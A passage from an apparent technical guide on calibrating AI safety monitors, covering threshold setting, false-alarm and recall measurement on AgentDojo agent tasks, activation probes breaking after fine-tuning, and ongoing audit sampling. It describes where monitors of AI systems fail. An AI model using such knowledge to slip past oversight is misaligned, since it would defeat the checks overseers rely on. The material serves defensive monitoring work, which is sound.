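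The fourth task, on a browser agent, had only 23 harmless calibration cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so the procedure did not set a threshold. Without a threshold, the monitor could not raise any alarms, so reporting its zero false alarms as a success would have been misleading.

The AgentDojo result supports only limited conclusions. The plan required at least 40 unsafe cases, but the test had 38, so Gao labels it as having insufficient support. With 0 of 38 caught, true recall could still be as high as about 9%, which would also be poor. The AUROC of 0.92 is measured on single attempts, while recall is measured on whole cases of ten attempts, and this accounts for part of the contrast between them.

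The number of attempts per case can greatly affect a monitor's recall. When Gao repeated the analysis with one attempt per case, the recall of a text-based monitor at the 10% setting ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which attempt was used. So a threshold set for one way of using a monitor can't be assumed to work for another.

The overall false-alarm rate can also hide where the false alarms are concentrated. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of all AgentDojo cases but in 14% of those involving Slack, a workplace chat program. Similarly, most of a harm monitor's false alarms could fall on a single language or group of users.

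### Keeping thresholds valid

A monitor's precision falls when a harm becomes rarer in the traffic, even if the monitor stays the same. With the high threshold from the F1 example, 64% of flags are correct when 300 texts per million are threats, but only 38% are correct when 100 per million are.

A change in the harmless texts can invalidate the threshold. Bista and colleagues note that if the distribution of harmless texts shifts by an amount ε, the guaranteed limit rises from α to α + ε. Suppose a new feature for writing crime fiction accounts for 1% of harmless traffic. In the worst case, the monitor flags all of it, and a limit of 0.1% rises to 1.1%.

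A new category adds its own false alarms, even if separate heads on an unchanged body keep the old scores the same. In GLiGuard, each label's representation depends on all the other labels in the input. A fifteenth category could therefore change the scores of the other 14, and the team would have to recheck every threshold.

Probes are particularly at risk when the monitored model is updated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) finds that quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, leaves most probes intact, but that fine-tuning often makes them unreliable. The information the probe needs is usually still in the activations, but no longer in the direction the probe measures. Realigning the old and new activations sometimes repairs the probe and requires no labels. The failure isn't visible in normal operation, so the team should test its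 probes after every change to the model's weights.

Bista and colleagues recommend that after any change to a scoring model, a team freeze the new version, score a fresh set of harmless examples, and only then set the threshold and deploy the model. They also warn that confirmed harmless examples are rarely a random sample. If a team uses only texts that the old monitor did not flag, the set contains none of that monitor's false alarms. The highest scores in the set are then too low, which makes the new threshold too low as well.

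An ongoing random audit sample avoids this bias because people label its texts regardless of score. With 5,000 texts a month, the team has enough harmless examples to check a false-positive limit of 0.1% after one month and 0.015% after about four. The team can rescore the same texts with each new version of the monitor and drop the oldest ones as traffic changes. If the operator acts on whole conversations, the sample must also consist of whole conversations.

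The audit also shows when a threshold has stopped working. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, 5,000 harmless texts should cause about five false alarms in a category. Twelve or more would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time, so the team should investigate. But with 14 categories and 12 audits a year, the team should expect about one such result a year even if nothing has changed.

The audit takes much longer to reveal missed cases. A category with a base rate of 0.03% contributes one or two true cases a month to the audit, so recall could halve without anyone noticing for a long time. The team can get an earlier warning by counting flags in all traffic every day. If flags for threats suddenly drop from 280 to 150 per million, either users are making fewer threats or the monitor is missing more of them. Labelling extra texts just below the threshold will often show which it is, unless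 the missed threats get very low scores.
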